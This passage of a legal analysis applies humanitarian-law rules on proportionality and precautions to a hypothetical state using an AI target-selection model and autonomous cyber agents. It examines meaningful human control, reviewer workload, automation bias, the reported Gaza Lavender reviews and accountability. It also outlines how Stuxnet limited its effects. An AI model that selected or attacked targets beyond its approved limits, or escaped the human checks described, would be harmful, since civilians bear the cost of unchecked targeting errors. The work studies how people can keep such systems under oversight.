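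This works only if the limits cover every serious harm the agent could cause, and if conditions stay much the same until it acts. If State A cancels the raid, the advantage may disappear while the risk to the clinics remains. A hospital could also move its records into one of the approved systems after the officers' check. Six hours leaves less time for such changes than a month.

The software must also be able to apply the limits. An order to attack 20 listed databases requires the agent only to recognise those systems, but to disable no more than one clinic, it must work out which systems clinics depend on. The commander would then be relying on the model's estimate of harm. If the order is only to disrupt air-defence supply, the commander has no defined set of attacks to judge in advance.

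### Two hundred small attacks

State A's model might propose 200 attacks, each expected to cause little harm. EJIL: Talk!'s *Chatham House Report on Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* explains that the proportionality rule compares the harm and advantage of a specific attack. The ICRC accepts that if a cyber operation is part of a coordinated attack, the commander should consider the advantage of the whole attack, provided that attack is a finite operation.

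The 200 attacks are therefore connected by the commander's plan, not by the fact that one model chose them. If State A carries them out together to cut off radar parts before a raid, it can count their combined advantage. It should then count their combined harm too, or it would be comparing the benefit of 200 attacks with the harm from one. If the attacks serve separate purposes over several months, the commander should normally assess each separately.

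Margulies argues that international law also allows a state facing a series of related "pinprick" cyber attacks to consider their total effect when it decides how much force to use in self-defence. That rule concerns the resort to force and doesn't settle how commanders should assess their own attacks under IHL.

Assessing each use of a tool separately can hide a large cumulative risk. If State A used the clinic tool 69 times, and each use had an independent 1 per cent chance of spreading, at least one outbreak would be slightly more likely than not. With 200 uses, the chance would be about 87 per cent. A commander who applied the Harvard Manual's threshold to each use separately would count no clinics all 200 times, even though the campaign would probably disable 400.

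The uses might not be independent either. If the model consistently fails to identify clinics that rent space on commercial servers, the error will recur across the whole list, and the total harm could be far above the estimate.

Even when the commander assesses each attack separately, the damage from earlier attacks affects how much harm the next one is likely to cause. Closing one clinic in a district with ten is less serious than closing the last one still open. State A's officers therefore need to know which services are already down before they approve another target.

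## What precautions are owed before and during an operation?

A proportionate attack on a verified military objective can still be unlawful if the attacker could feasibly have done less harm to civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I adds precautions to the rules on distinction and proportionality. Queguiner of the ICRC treats these precautions as binding and notes that they apply even when the attack itself is lawful.

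Rules 114 to 120 of Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* cover the attacker's precautions. They correspond to Rules 52 to 58 of the 2013 edition. According to Schmitt, the second edition renumbered all the rules and modified several.

### Constant care

Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects "in the conduct of military operations". SIPRI, a peace research institute, separates this general duty from the specific precautions for attacks. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol defines military operations as any movements, manoeuvres and other activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". When State A's operators plant dormant access in a radar-parts factory during the war, they are preparing for combat, so they owe constant care even though they haven't attacked anything. It is less clear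 that the duty covers spying on a trade ministry, which may have no connection to the fighting.

The Tallinn experts thought that everyone involved in a cyber operation must stay alert to its effects on civilians in every phase and try to avoid unnecessary ones. For example, a fast network scan can crash old industrial equipment, so State A should slow down its mapping software or keep it away from systems that might run a water utility.

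NATO CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* explains that the care required increases with the risk to civilians. The duty to take precautions prescribes no particular measures, and outsiders would find it hard to prove a breach. The experts' most practical suggestion was to have technical specialists advise the planners where feasible, because the people who approve cyber operations may not fully understand them.

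### What "feasible" means

Like target verification, most other precautions for attacks are required only if they are feasible. Feasibility depends on humanitarian as well as military circumstances. Schmitt's 2013 commentary gives the example of mapping an enemy network to predict the effects of an attack. Mapping may not be feasible if it would reveal the operation and let the enemy prepare a defence, but the attacker still can't guess. If State A can't find out what part of a system does, it may have to leave that part alone or call off the attack.

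A commander who skips the mapping in order to protect friendly forces or capabilities may argue that it wasn't feasible. Most of the Tallinn experts would not let the commander also count that protection as military advantage in the proportionality assessment, though a minority would.

Margulies, in a chapter for Liivoja and Väljataga, adds three reasons a precaution may not be feasible: cost, technical limits and the wish to keep a tool secret for later use. These reasons weaken as technology gets cheaper and more widely known. If State A owns software that can trace which clinics depend on a server and costs almost nothing to run, the state will struggle to argue that the check wasn't feasible.

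The standard may be slightly lower at sea and in the air, where Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions". Most of the Tallinn experts would not have required a state attacking a warship's network to map all the infrastructure connected to the ship. A minority of them, like the ICRC, saw no practical difference between the two standards.

### Choosing the means of attack

The duty to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm applies even if the expected harm is well below the level that proportionality forbids.

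Under Rule 116 of Tallinn Manual 2.0, planners have to consider both cyber and conventional options. If State A could stop a depot's deliveries equally well by disabling its ordering software or by bombing the building, it would normally have to disable the software, because people may be working nearby. It does not have to choose a method that offers less military advantage. The comparison includes indirect harm, so the cyber option could be the wrong choice if the same software runs a hospital's supplies.

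The 2013 commentary describes an attacker who wants to get malware into a closed military network on a thumb drive. Someone might also plug the drive into a computer on a civilian network. The attacker must consider that possibility and, if feasible, design the malware to do less harm there.

Margulies also proposes that an attacker should use several models to check each other's outputs, much as an aircraft should not rely on a single sensor. This would help State A only if the models had different weaknesses, since two models trained on the same outdated contracts might make the same mistake. He would also require an attacker to help repair unintended damage where feasible, for example by supplying a software patch through a neutral organisation. He acknowledges that this proposal goes furthest beyond existing law.

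### Stuxnet's built-in limits

The 2013 commentary uses Stuxnet to show how an attacker can design malware to limit harm. Stuxnet looked for a particular type of industrial control system with a specific combination of hardware and software, including the Siemens program Step 7. It activated its destructive functions only if it found that combination. It also had an expiry date, 24 June 2012, after which it stopped operating.

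Stuxnet nevertheless spread to many computers outside the Natanz plant, including in other countries. Its target condition restricted where it caused physical damage, but not where it copied itself, so owners still had to find and remove it. The Tallinn experts wrote only that the operation "appears to have been planned with this Rule in mind". No state acknowledged using Stuxnet in an armed conflict, and experts disagree about whether the operation would have triggered IHL by itself. The operation is therefore an example of useful precautions, but not of a state accepting that Article 57 required them.

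State A could build similar limits into software that attacks the targets on its approved list. It could block connections to every other address, set an expiry time and make the software stop if the target's configuration has changed. These controls would work even if the model's ranking were wrong, as long as State A had approved the right systems.

Suppliers would be harder to single out with a target condition like Stuxnet's. The equipment at Natanz was unusual enough to identify the site, but an air force depot and a grocery wholesaler might run the same stock-keeping program. State A would need to add something specific to the depot, such as a confirmed machine identifier, which could become outdated. An expiry date limits how long the software can act on old information.

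### Choosing the least dangerous target

When an attacker can choose between several military objectives "for obtaining a similar military advantage", Article 57(3) requires the attacker to select the one whose attack is expected to cause the least danger to civilian lives and civilian objects. This rule affects a target-selection model more directly than any other precaution because it governs the order in which State A should consider lawful targets.

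Suppose State A wants to delay a shipment of radar parts by two days. Its analysts have verified three military objectives, and disabling any one of them would cause that delay. An objective's dependent civilian systems are those that would stop working if an attack on it succeeded.

| Target | Probability of access | Dependent civilian systems |
|---|---|---|
| Regional switching centre | 0.9 | 40 |
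| Freight company's dispatch server | 0.7 | 5 |
| Military ordering server | 0.6 | 0 |

A model that ranks by access would put the switching centre first and the ordering server last. If the military advantages are similar, Article 57(3) points to the ordering server.

In a comparable example from the Tallinn commentary, an attacker wants to disrupt enemy command and control and could attack either a dual-use power grid or the command network itself. If attacking the network would have the same military effect with less civilian harm, the attacker must choose that option, even though the harm from attacking the grid would be proportionate.

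**Does a better chance of success count as a greater advantage?** State A's commander might reply that a target with a 90 per cent chance of access offers a greater advantage than one with a 60 per cent chance. Multiplying each target's chance of access by the two-day delay gives an expected delay of 1.8 days for the switching centre, 1.4 for the dispatch server and 1.2 for the ordering server. The commander could cite Schmitt and Schauss, who multiply the value of an effect by its probability when they assess proportionality. It would be odd to consider the chance of success in that assessment but ignore it when choosing between targets.

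The Tallinn experts considered the chance of success at a different point. For them, a choice is "possible" only if the alternatives are reasonable in terms of practicality, military viability and technological prospect of success. A target with a 2 per cent chance of access would probably fail that test, but one with a 60 per cent chance should pass. The experts then asked whether attacking the alternative would achieve comparable, though not necessarily identical, military effects. All three of State A's targets would produce the same delay, so this reading favours the ordering server.

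The text of Article 57(3) does not rule out the commander's reading, which is reasonable if State A can make only one attempt. A 40 per cent chance of failure is serious when aircrews will fly past those radars the same night. This reading still requires someone to decide how close two expected advantages must be to count as "similar". If the margin were 10 per cent below the highest, only the switching centre would qualify. A 25 per cent margin would add the dispatch server, and a 35 per cent margin would also add the ordering server. The law gives no figure, so the commander should set the margin with legal advice instead of leaving it to whoever writes the ranking code.

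The reply is much weaker if State A can try more than one target. Its operators could quietly try to enter all three systems, then decide which to disable once they know which attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the results would be as follows.

| Least dangerous system that operators can enter | Probability |
|---|---|
| Military ordering server | 60% |
| Freight company's dispatch server | 28% |
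| Regional switching centre | 10.8% |
| None | 1.2% |

If State A tried all three targets and chose the least dangerous one available, it would have a 98.8 per cent chance of entering at least one, compared with 90 per cent if it tried only the switching centre. It would disable an average of 5.7 civilian systems instead of 36.

This plan fits the Tallinn experts' view that the advantage should be judged in light of the whole operation. It also suits cyber operations, where breaking into a system and disabling it are separate steps. Once State A's operators are inside the ordering server, the original 60 per cent estimate no longer matters, but it is still uncertain whether they can disable the server as planned.

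The attempts may not be independent, though, because a failed intrusion could alert State B, which might then close the same weakness in the other two systems. If a failed attempt on the ordering server made the other two unreachable, starting there would leave State A with only a 60 per cent chance of success. State A would need evidence of this risk, since an attacker could otherwise cite it to justify always choosing the easiest target.

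If the operators can enter only the switching centre, Article 57(3) no longer requires them to choose another target. The commander must still assess whether the harm to the 40 civilian systems would be excessive and look for a way to disable only the military traffic.

The number of dependent systems is only a rough measure of danger, so State A's model would need to describe the likely harm, or at least identify what those systems do. Losing five computers that control dialysis machines would be more serious than losing 40 office printers. The Tallinn experts limited "danger" to death, injury, damage and destruction, including indirect effects, though most of them also included loss of function in some circumstances.

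The software would also need to show alternatives. An officer who sees only the switching centre can check whether attacking it is lawful in other respects, but can't tell whether attacking a different target would achieve the same result with less danger to civilians. The software could group targets by the effect State A wants, remove those where an attack has no reasonable prospect of success, and list the rest starting with the least dangerous to attack.

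Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor and former adviser to US commanders, argues more broadly in Liivoja and Väljataga that Article 57(3) favours using autonomous systems if they can gather and assess information about targets better than people can. He also accepts that a system making this choice itself must be able to make it correctly, which a state would have to test. A model could find alternatives that a small planning staff would miss, but a longer list of feasible alternatives also makes it harder for State A to claim that it had no choice.

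Unlike the other parts of Article 57, paragraph 3 does not specify whom it binds. The Tallinn experts therefore applied the rule to everyone involved in selecting or approving the target or carrying out the attack. State A can't leave the comparison entirely to the last officer in the process.

The rule may not bind states outside the Protocol. A substantial majority of the Tallinn experts considered it customary law, but a minority disagreed. If the minority is right, such a state could choose the switching centre because it is easier to access, as long as the attack was proportionate and the state minimised harm in other feasible ways. State A is a party to the Protocol, so the treaty binds it either way.

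### Cancelling or suspending the attack

The duty in Article 57(2)(b) to call off an unlawful attack also applies if the target turns out to have special protection, though suspending the attack may be enough. The Tallinn experts read the duty of constant care as requiring the attacker to monitor the operation for as long as feasible, rather than simply wait to learn of a problem.

In one example, a state plants malware in an enemy's military communication network before a war. When the state prepares to activate it, the malware reports that the enemy has recently connected its emergency services to the same network. The state must suspend the attack until it can establish, for example through more reconnaissance, that the harm would not be excessive.

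Malware waiting for a trigger may leave months to check again and stop the attack, while an attack that finishes within seconds may leave no time. Jensen compares the second case to firing a missile that nobody can recall. He argues that autonomous systems must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to information they receive from outside or discover themselves. But if a weapon can't be recalled, the attacker can apply this rule only until launch.

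The Tallinn experts expected an attacker to examine an operation more carefully beforehand if monitoring it would be difficult. The computers at Natanz were cut off from the internet, so Stuxnet's makers could not count on sending it a command to stop. Its built-in expiry date would stop it without a command, but could not stop it sooner if an unexpected danger to civilians arose.

State A also needs a way to pass new information to the people and software carrying out the attack. If an analyst learns at noon that a supplier has ended its military contract, correcting the ranked list is not enough, because an agent that received its targets at 11 a.m. might still attack the supplier at 1 p.m. State A should link each approval to the evidence behind it, so that a change in the evidence automatically suspends the operation until someone has checked it. Human supervisors, software or both could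 do the checking.

### Warning civilians

Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it. Most of the Tallinn experts applied the duty only where civilians risk injury or death, so in their view an attack expected to damage civilian computers without endangering anyone would not require a warning. A minority interpreted the rule more broadly.

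A warning is effective if the people concerned are likely to receive it, understand it and have time to act. It does not have to be the best warning available. Before attacking an internet provider with both military and civilian customers, State A could announce the attack through national news media instead of messaging every customer. It could also warn State B's government, if it had good reason to expect the government to inform the public.

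State B could use a warning to disconnect the target, install a patch or remove State A's access. The experts accepted that an attacker need not give a warning if the attack requires surprise, and thought warnings would seldom be feasible in cyber operations. A general warning may still be possible. For example, State A could announce that it will attack dual-use power plants but not say which ones, which would give hospitals time to test their generators.

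An attacker may also issue a false warning as a ruse, perhaps to make the enemy take its military systems offline, but not if this would lead civilians to ignore genuine warnings later.

### Does speed reduce what is feasible?

Software can choose and attack targets faster than people can check them. In her workshop report for the Lieber Institute, Klonowska explains that, on common interpretations of the reasonable commander standard, fewer precautions are feasible when operations move faster. Acting on an AI system's output without further verification may therefore sometimes be reasonable. She also reports concerns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This bias may lead people to skip checks even when they have enough time for them.

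Under a stricter reading of Article 57, an attacker couldn't choose a pace that prevents precautions and then use the lack of time as an excuse. The usual definition of "feasible" refers to all the circumstances at the time, but doesn't settle whether these include circumstances the attacker created. The duty of constant care supports the stricter reading, as does the Tallinn experts' view that an attacker may have to hold back if it can't gather enough information.

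Whether a quick check is acceptable should depend on why the commander is in a hurry. If State B's malware is disabling a hospital network and State A has seconds to stop it, a slow check could leave patients in danger. A commander who attacks suppliers through access that operators have held for weeks has more time. If checking one nomination takes 20 minutes, five officers would need a little over 13 hours to check 200. If the commander gives them one hour, they will have 90 seconds for each nomination. A sudden threat might justify that deadline, but the model's ability to produce the list in one minute would not.

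Margulies argues that a state using autonomous cyber agents must, where feasible, gather intelligence on likely adversaries in advance, so that its response can be both quick and informed. He also warns that rigid restrictions would give an advantage to states that strike first and ignore the law.

Advance work would make fast operations safer, but it can't replace a later check for changes. It would also encourage states to break into each other's networks in peacetime, which may violate sovereignty and increase the risk that a defender mistakes preparation for an attack. The stricter reading seems better for State A's planned operations, and it would still let State A attack quickly once its officers had finished the checks that time reasonably allowed.

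### What the defender owes

State B has to protect its civilians too. Article 58 of the Protocol requires each party, to the maximum extent feasible, to keep civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives and to take other necessary precautions against the dangers of military operations. The corresponding Tallinn rule is Rule 121.

For computer networks, this could mean separating military systems from civilian ones and disconnecting critical civilian infrastructure from the internet. The Tallinn experts also suggested backing up important civilian data, arranging quick repairs and keeping spare network capacity. Backups can be especially useful because they preserve the data even if the attacker chooses the wrong target.

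Complete separation is often impossible. State B's military, for example, may have to send messages through commercial cables and routers. The duty does not forbid such dual-use systems. Most of the experts applied the duty to all civilian cyber infrastructure in territory that a party controls, while a minority excluded systems that the party has no actual power over. The majority also limited the duty to the dangers of attacks, but a minority would have extended it to other cyber operations.

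Separating State B's military systems from civilian ones would make State A's model more reliable, since a system on a purely military network is easier to classify than a rented server shared with a school. State B may resist separation because a separate network could identify its military systems to State A, whereas a commercial data centre might hide them.

If State B places military data beside a school's records, it may violate its duty to separate them where feasible. This would not necessarily violate the ban on human shields, which protects civilians but not civilian objects in general. The law expressly forbids using medical facilities as shields, and the Tallinn experts thought it reasonable to extend that prohibition to medical computer systems.

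State B's failure would not release State A from its own duties. Some of the experts would consider that failure when judging whether State A had taken enough precautions, because poor separation can leave an attacker with fewer feasible options. State A would still have to look for a way to reach the military data without deleting the school's records.

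## What would meaningful human control consist of?

The targeting rules don't settle how many people must take part in choosing a target or how well they must understand the model. Most writers discuss this as a question of meaningful human control. The idea has wide support, but Ekelhof (2019) complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that nobody knew what it meant. The main accounts were written with physical weapons in mind, and they would impose different requirements on State A.

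### Control over each attack

The British group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, did the most to bring the term "meaningful human control" into the debate. It wants people to reason legally and morally about each attack, and would prohibit weapons that do not allow this.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2021), a briefing first written for diplomats in 2016, starts from two premises. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding why, does not really control the machine. Roff and Moyes conclude that meaningful control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user with accurate information about the aim, the technology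 and the setting. It also requires that someone can intervene in time and that someone is accountable.

They place this control at the tactical level. Approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. State A's officer would therefore have to decide on each attack with the evidence at hand, not just a system's name and a score.

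The account is harder to apply if State A wipes 200 suppliers' databases at the same moment and calls this one attack. Roff and Moyes accept that a single attack can involve several targets and that the law sets no clear limit. They warn against defining an attack too broadly, because the commander then knows less about each place where force will be used. Their warning is consistent with the duty to verify, which applies to each database separately.

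This account asks nothing of State A when it only spies, since copying files is not an attack.

### Tracking reasons and tracing outcomes

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. One of them, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons or the relevant facts change. The paper's example is a model that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

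State A's model could have the same fault. If every air force depot in its training data ran one stock-keeping program, the model might have learned to recognise the program instead of the military use. Engineers could test this by changing one fact at a time, showing the model a grocer that runs the program and then a depot that has switched to another. They should also check that the target list changes when the reasons for choosing targets change, for example when lawyers decide that oil exporters are not lawful targets.

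The "tracing" condition requires at least one person to both understand what the system can do and realise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail this test even though everyone means well. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. State A would be in this position if its engineers knew what a score of "0.9" meant but the approving officer mistook it for the chance that the target was lawful.

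A system can meet both conditions and still be used wrongly. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with IHL, the commander controls the weapon and is to blame.

### Control spread across the targeting process

Ekelhof, who spoke with more than 50 practitioners, thinks the debate focuses too much on the person who fires the weapon. An article on the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) page describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound at night in heavy rain. The pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates and an estimate of the civilian harm, but will probably never see the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and satellite signals guide it down. The pilot gathers no intelligence about the target and does no legal analysis.

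Even on this routine mission with a crewed aircraft, the pilot seems to exercise little of the control that people demand over autonomous weapons. Ekelhof argues that the control is spread among the intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders who chose and approved the target earlier. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* extends the argument to developers, designers and campaign planners.

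The account suits cyber units, where the operator who runs a tool is often not the analyst who studied the target. But the F-16 pilot can rely on the earlier stages because people did that work. If State A's model identifies the depot, estimates the harm and proposes the attack, one piece of software has replaced several of those people. State A should therefore ask which of its staff looked at evidence that did not come from the model.

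In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) make a related criticism of the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough. They argue that such control may work for targets known in advance, but leaves the weapon unrestrained after planning, when conditions may change.

### Control that varies with context

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose matching the amount of human control to the mission, the setting and the way the system works. They adapt a five-level scale, and the table adds examples from State A to it.

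| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | An officer picks the depot from intelligence files |
| 2 | A program suggests alternatives and a human chooses | The model shows three ways to delay the radar parts |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | An officer accepts or rejects each nomination |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can veto | An agent disables systems while an operator watches |
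| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | An agent receives only the aim of disrupting supply |

Their default is level 1 or 2, unless states agree on an exception. They would allow level 3 for targets that people had already chosen during planning, where the operator only confirms that nothing has changed. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive systems that target objects, such as those that shoot down incoming shells. They reject level 5 unless the limits on time and place are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target. Learned behaviour is harder to predict, which is a reason to require more control.

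An officer who approves or rejects nominations works at level 3, so State A's ordinary arrangement would fall short of this default. The model found the targets, so nobody had chosen them during planning. At level 2, the officer would see the alternatives needed for the comparison under Article 57(3). War on the Rocks (2026) uses the term "triage trap" for software that filters out alternatives before the commander sees them.

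Militaries sometimes reach similar conclusions. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile searched for targets inside an area the operator had marked out. That way of selecting targets did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. A cyber agent told to disable any air force system it finds on a given network would work much like the early Brimstone.

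Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, try to measure control. They rate from 0 to 1 a state's understanding of its system (U) and its ability to predict the system's targets (P), override the system (O), intervene in time (T) and audit the system afterwards (A).

Control score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Stuxnet scores 0.44. The pass mark is 0.875 if the most civilian-looking target has an 85 per cent chance of being civilian, and it rises to 0.98 for wholly civilian targets. Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative. They also acknowledge that a system with only 0.6 for override and perfect marks elsewhere would total 0.88, enough to pass at 0.875. A bigger problem is that the pass mark allows an attack on a target that the commander thinks is 85 per cent likely to be civilian. A commander should not attack such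 a target however good the controls are, which makes the five questions more useful than the total.

### Is the amount of control the right question?

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (*International Law Studies*), argues that focusing on the amount of human control misses the most important question, which is whether an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets in compliance with IHL. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not human judgement, and says machines may one day do that analysis as well as people or better. He also notes that states disagree about whether the law requires human involvement in target selection at all.

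The ICRC wants people to make the legal judgements. In the statement that Jensen quotes, it adds that AI systems must be designed to let them do so, and it expressly includes cyber weapons and decision-support systems.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that machines might follow the law better than soldiers do. They still object, because international humanitarian law (IHL) permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. A soldier can hold fire, while a machine might use force to the full extent the law allows. They base this freedom to refrain on human dignity. They concede that IHL does not address the matter, find more support in human rights law, and doubt that states will agree.

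Their argument is weaker for a stock database than for a person targeted by a drone. It still has some force in cyber operations, because a commander may decline a lawful attack on a telephone exchange for humanitarian reasons that no score includes.

Roff and Moyes instead reply that demanding legal compliance achieves little if states can stretch terms such as "attack" to suit the technology.

Heller is closer to Jensen and challenges objections that depend on machines not being human, such as the claim that a combatant must risk sacrifice and suffer psychologically in order to kill. Bo (2025) rejects framing the debate as a contest between human error and machine error. That seems right for a target-selection model, since the mistakes that matter usually happen when the model mislabels a system and a person fails to notice.

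Jensen is right to object to human control for its own sake, because a person who checks nothing does not help State A comply with Article 57. But State A has no complete record of which systems are military, so it discovers the model's mistakes mainly by having people examine its nominations. For now, then, State A needs human control to gather evidence on Jensen's question of whether the model complies.

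### Where people can exercise control

People can shape what a target-selection model does at seven points. The table shows what happens to each point if State A also lets the model act on the targets it selects.

| Point of control | What people decide | If the model also acts |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the model should look for | Survives |
| Training data | Which past examples it learns from, and their labels | Survives, but no reviewer catches the effects of a wrong label |
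| Permitted target classes | Which kinds of system it may propose | Survives if separate software enforces the limit |
| Threshold | How high a score must be | Survives, but becomes the decision to attack |
| Approval | Whether to attack a particular system | Disappears, unless people approved a list beforehand |
| Monitoring | Whether the operation is going as planned | Survives only if people can keep up |
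| Stopping | When to call it off | Survives only until the harm is irreversible |

The effect of the threshold changes most. A threshold that produces 600 nominations gives the officers 600 files to read, but an agent acting on the same threshold would carry out 600 attacks. An engineer who lowers it slightly to find more depots would then also be authorising attacks on more civilian systems, perhaps without any lawyer hearing of the change.

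Whether an operator can stop an action depends on how much time passes between when the operator can see it and when nobody can undo it. For a command that wipes a disk, this may be a few seconds. State A could lengthen the interval by having its agent encrypt a database first and delete it an hour later. If an analyst found during that hour that the database belonged to a grocer, State A could still release the key, though the grocer would have lost up to an hour of business.

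*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) proposes that when a system will act too fast for people to follow, commanders should make their decisions beforehand. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients decide on their treatment before they become unable to choose. Commanders would watch the system in simulations slowed to human speed, then sign a directive that sets out what it may do. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this. Like the advance limits that Trumbull proposes, the method suits an agent confined to approved databases better than one that searches for its own targets.

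### Four reviewers and 600 nominations

Approval is the safeguard militaries mention most, and its value depends on how much work reviewers can do. Suppose State A's model produces 600 nominations a day and four reviewers work six hours each. Together they have 1,440 minutes, or 2.4 minutes per nomination. If two reviewers must examine each nomination, each reviewer has 1.2 minutes to do so.

If a proper check takes 20 minutes, 600 nominations would take 200 hours, which is a day's work for 34 reviewers. The existing four could check 72 in a day. If they first spent one minute on each nomination to discard the obvious mistakes, they would have time for 42 proper checks.

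With the better of the two models tested earlier, about 57 of the 600 systems would be civilian. If hurried reviewers caught half of them, they would approve about 28 civilian systems that day. With the worse model, about 503 would be civilian, and reviewers who caught half would approve about 250.

State A can test whether its reviewers check targets before approving them. If only 16 per cent of a list is military and they approve 95 per cent of it, the review is not working. State A could also plant known civilian systems in the queue. If the reviewers rejected all 59 planted systems, it could be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 95 per cent of civilian systems, provided the planted ones were as hard to recognise as the real ones.

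Air defence systems provide a precedent for approval losing its value. According to the report *Meaning-less Human Control*, automation has in some situations made human control over these systems "effectively meaningless".

### Do reviewers trust the machine too much?

The usual fear is automation bias, but recent experiments with military participants give a mixed picture.

In May 2025 researchers gave 236 West Point cadets a hypothetical target-identification task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries. Defense One (2026) reported that the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an automation-bias error and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. West Point had made AI a special focus of teaching that year, but the comparison does not establish that the teaching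 caused the difference, because cadets differ from the public in other ways.

An earlier survey experiment with 9,000 people tested how trust in AI changes with knowledge of it. The researchers expected people who know almost nothing about AI to distrust it, those who know a little to trust it too much, and those who know a lot to be more balanced. If they are right, a short introductory course could make State A's reviewers worse by leading them to trust AI too much.

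A larger military study found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants were strongly reluctant to rely on the system (algorithm aversion), especially when the expected civilian harm was high. Explanations of the system's output reduced this reluctance.

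An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers warn against relying too much on a single study.

These results do not show that reviewers catch mistakes. Someone who distrusts the model may reject its correct nominations along with its wrong ones, and a persuasive explanation may lead a reviewer to accept a bad nomination. The aversion was strongest when many civilians were at risk, so it might be weaker for a reviewer looking at a server's address, which makes the possible harm less vivid.

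Researchers have studied cyber units much less. A doctoral researcher who examined 30 government oversight documents found only two that explicitly addressed automation bias.

### Human review in Gaza

The most detailed public account of people approving AI-generated targets in war comes from Gaza. The Israeli military has reportedly used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and one called Lavender to identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published testimony from six unnamed intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said that after a manual check of several hundred names found the system about 90 per cent accurate, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the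 main check was that the person was male.

The Israeli military disputed this. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants, that the system in question was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. No public record shows how long reviewers spent or how many nominations they rejected.

If the officers' account is accurate, each target got about a seventh of the time that State A's reviewers have. A 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and checking that a target was male would not reveal the error for any of the men among them.

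This testimony and *Black Box Warfare* could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Participants in an experiment can refuse a strike without consequences for themselves. The officers described pressure from above to produce more targets, under a policy that already treated the list as reliable. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and how an organisation evaluates its staff determine whether people use their judgement or treat it as a delay. A reviewer who distrusts the model may still approve its nominations if the daily quota leaves no time for anything else.

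### Who answers for a wrong choice?

Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on the haulage firm that now carries only groceries and approves it as a target. State A then destroys the firm's booking system in an operation that counts as an attack.

State A is responsible for what its cyber command does. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state. Nayak and colleagues point out that this holds whether a human or a machine performed the act. State A's responsibility would be less clear if it had worked through a private group of hackers. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" over the operation and found that financing a group, equipping it and selecting its targets did not meet that test.

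The conduct must also break a rule. State A might not have violated Article 57 if it had done everything feasible and made a reasonable mistake. That would be hard to argue after a two-minute check on a system that its operators had been able to reach for weeks. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the Protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands".

*Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes the doctrine of command responsibility as a model for defining meaningful human control. A commander who orders a war crime is responsible for the order. The doctrine also covers superiors who had effective control over their subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits a machine-learning system's mistake badly, because software cannot commit a crime and a reviewer's honest error is not a crime.

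Roff and Moyes prefer to treat the weapon as a tool, so that commanders answer for how they use it. This works better for State A. Its commander decided how many reviewers to assign and how many nominations they had to clear, though not to target the haulage firm. The argument has limits where the commander had little choice. In a scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, a commander has 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from a partner country's model. The commander neither built nor reviewed the model and cannot fully audit it.

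An individual's criminal liability usually depends on intent. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to attack civilian objects intentionally. A reviewer who saw the grocery orders and approved the attack anyway could be guilty, but one who misread the file would not be. The hard case is a reviewer who approves hundreds of nominations unread, knowing that many are probably civilian. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones, so Roff and Moyes go too far when they write that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness in hostilities. However, lawyers generally read the Rome Statute as requiring more than recklessness.

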